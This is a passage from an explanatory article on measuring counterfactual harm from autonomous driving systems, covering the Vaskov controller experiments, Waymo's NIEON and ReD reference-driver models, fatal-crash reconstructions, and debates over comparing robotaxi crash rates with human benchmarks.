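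With 20,000 randomly drawn starts, chance could shift a figure like 11% by only about half a percentage point. Training is less predictable, and the tables give one result per method with no spread across training runs, so it is hard to tell whether the small gaps in the rover task would reappear after retraining.

No controller met the third constraint, which requires expected harm to be zero. Even if a controller had done no harm from any of the 20,000 starts, that would not have proved that it met the constraint. It would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that its probability of harm was below about 0.015%. The simulations also had no other road users, and the experimenters could read the noise directly from the simulator.

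### What the braking default hid

Vaskov and colleagues could not calculate which starting states make a violation unavoidable, so they used the default's failures as a stand-in. But every trained controller stayed safe from some starting states where the default failed. The frequency of this, which they call the discovery rate, was 0.01 to 0.03 for the rover and 0.06 to 0.09 for the truck. The truck's default never swerves, and a default with evasive steering would have lowered the truck's rate.

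The discovery rate reflects only the failures that a trained controller avoided. If both the controller and the default crashed from a start where a better driver could have saved the truck, neither the discovery rate nor the harm figure would show it. In this experiment, the weak default did not visibly distort the results, since the truck controller with the lowest harm also had the fewest and mildest violations in absolute terms.

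Later work has moved away from vehicles or from harm. Li and colleagues cite the rover study, but they penalise harm in medical decisions and compare one action at a time. *Look Back* (2026) addresses the need for a simulator with readable noise. It trains a model on recorded data to predict what another action would have led to in the same circumstances. The method is designed to speed up learning. In one test, it needed a quarter as many real interactions as an ordinary method, and its advantage grew as the environment became noisier. An engineer who wanted to measure harm with such a model would still have to assume a coupling.

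### Replaying fatal crashes with an attentive driver

When the reference is a human, researchers have to replace the person with a model. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) did this for fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo, where all the authors worked, first released the study in 2022.

An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of the 107 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler between 2008 and 2017. Of these, 72 involved vehicles and roads that suited Waymo's software. The simulator put the software in the place of one of the drivers, and in some crashes it did so for each driver in turn:

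- In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver whose surprising move had started the crash. It never made such a move, and no collision followed.
- In 39 simulations, it replaced the driver who had to respond. Another vehicle hit it from behind in three of these. In 20, it avoided a collision without an emergency manoeuvre, and in 16 it had to brake hard or swerve.

Scanlon and colleagues reran only the last 16 with a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". NIEON is sober and always watches the danger, which no real driver does. Its reaction times, braking and steering come from recordings of human crashes and near-crashes. Once it reacts, it reaches full braking in about 0.3 seconds. Waymo (2022) also evaluates new software releases by comparing them with NIEON.

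Waymo's software avoided 12 of the 16 collisions and NIEON avoided 10. Relative to the original crashes, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. All the remaining collisions involved someone turning left across the car's path. The software's four collisions were among NIEON's six. Injury risk was lower with the software in all six cases, mainly because it reacted sooner. If injury risk is the loss, the software therefore did no counterfactual harm relative to NIEON in any of the 16 cases.

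Sixteen cases is a small sample, and only two of them ended in a collision for one driver but not the other. If the drivers were equally good, both of those cases would still favour Waymo a quarter of the time.

A bigger problem is that the study includes only crashes that human drivers had. This is like testing only conditions 1 to 5 of the ten road conditions, where the policy of holding course leads to a collision. Controller B would then look better than A, because the test would leave out condition 6, where B does harm. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that automated vehicles may get into kinds of trouble that don't appear in crashes between human drivers.

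The result also depends on assumptions about how drivers respond. NIEON has a single estimated reaction time for each situation, the reconstructions leave out most of the surrounding traffic, and the study didn't vary how the other driver behaved.

### Before the emergency

NIEON, the model of an attentive driver, takes over only when the conflict begins, at the speed and position the car has reached under Waymo's software. In one case, this made NIEON do worse than the real driver, who had been travelling just below the speed limit. The software drove at the limit, and NIEON couldn't brake in time to make up the difference.

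The comparison therefore tests reactions and ignores any caution or carelessness beforehand. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, makes this his main criticism of models like NIEON, which he considers useful but insufficient. Besides the Santa Monica collision, he applies it to a January 2026 crash in which a robotaxi from another company, Zoox, hit a car door that a driver was opening. Zoox called the contact unavoidable, but Koopman asks whether a careful driver who had just seen someone park would have expected the door to open and slowed down or moved over. He also expects the public to judge the claim "better than a human driver" crash by crash and not to be satisfied by a good average.

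In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor called ReD (Reference Driver), which can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and stays out of the conflict. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying research. Four of the seven authors work at Waymo and the others at Delft University of Technology. The model updates its beliefs as a scene develops, then brakes, swerves or does both. It needs no manual annotation, so it could run on thousands of scenarios.

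ReD addresses the criticism in principle, but how well it does so in practice depends on how early the analyst lets it take over. A driver who takes over one second before a child appears has little time to be careful. Waymo's announcement of the model included no results comparing its own cars with ReD, but the company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can run such tests.

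*Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which appeared before ReD, objects that existing reference models follow fixed rules and handle only one to three road users. A street outside a school at drop-off time has many more. The paper proposes training a large model on recorded human driving instead.

### Crash rates over 271 million miles

The other way to compare a car with human drivers is to count crashes on real roads. Waymo publishes this comparison for its driverless cars. The latest version covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways. It gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most.

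| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 58. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to test deaths separately.

These figures give no sign that the overall average hides a loss for one group. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The reduction was 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections but only 48% for rear-end collisions. An earlier company study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), reported the same kind of breakdown at 56.7 million miles.

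Teoh and colleagues, who found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), not for a developer. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

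Waymo's own comparison shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different crashes over different periods. But seen alone, they would give very different impressions of how Waymo's cars do there.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

The benchmark covers all human drivers, including careless and incompetent ones. Waymo replies that the comparison is meant to measure the effect on today's roads. Calculating a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers would require knowing how many miles people drive in that state, which nobody records. A partial substitute is to compare Waymo's cars with the newest human-driven ones, which have better safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study that made this comparison over 25.3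 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that comparing crashes per mile isn't valid if the places, roads or conditions differ. Waymo adjusts for place but concedes it can't adjust for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

It also raises the human injury rate to account for crashes that people don't report to the police, using a national estimate that 32% go unreported, though the true share may differ between cities. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

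Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have no occupants to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the reports that all US operators of automated vehicles must file. The vehicle was empty in 52% of driverless crashes. Among more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless vehicles and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless vehicles raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell about as much as crashes that caused injuries.

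Jang also found reason for caution about the operators' written accounts in these reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but a language model given only the accounts identified 7 of these crashes.

Jang instead used the recorded contact points to compare how often automated vehicles hit other vehicles and how often they were hit in the more serious rear-end crashes. For every 100 crashes in which another vehicle ran into the automated one, there were about 12 in which the automated one ran into another vehicle. For human drivers, the numbers are equal. The ratio would make automated vehicles look safer than they are if they caused rear-end crashes by braking abruptly. Jang found no sign of this in how often they were stationary when hit, but such data can't show whether a driver who braked more gently would have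 avoided a particular crash.

If the benchmark is right, the crash rates imply that Waymo's counterfactual harm is between 0 and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. To narrow this range, someone would have to replay the roughly 180 injury crashes in Waymo's record with a reference driver in place of Waymo's, as the company did for the Santa Monica crash.
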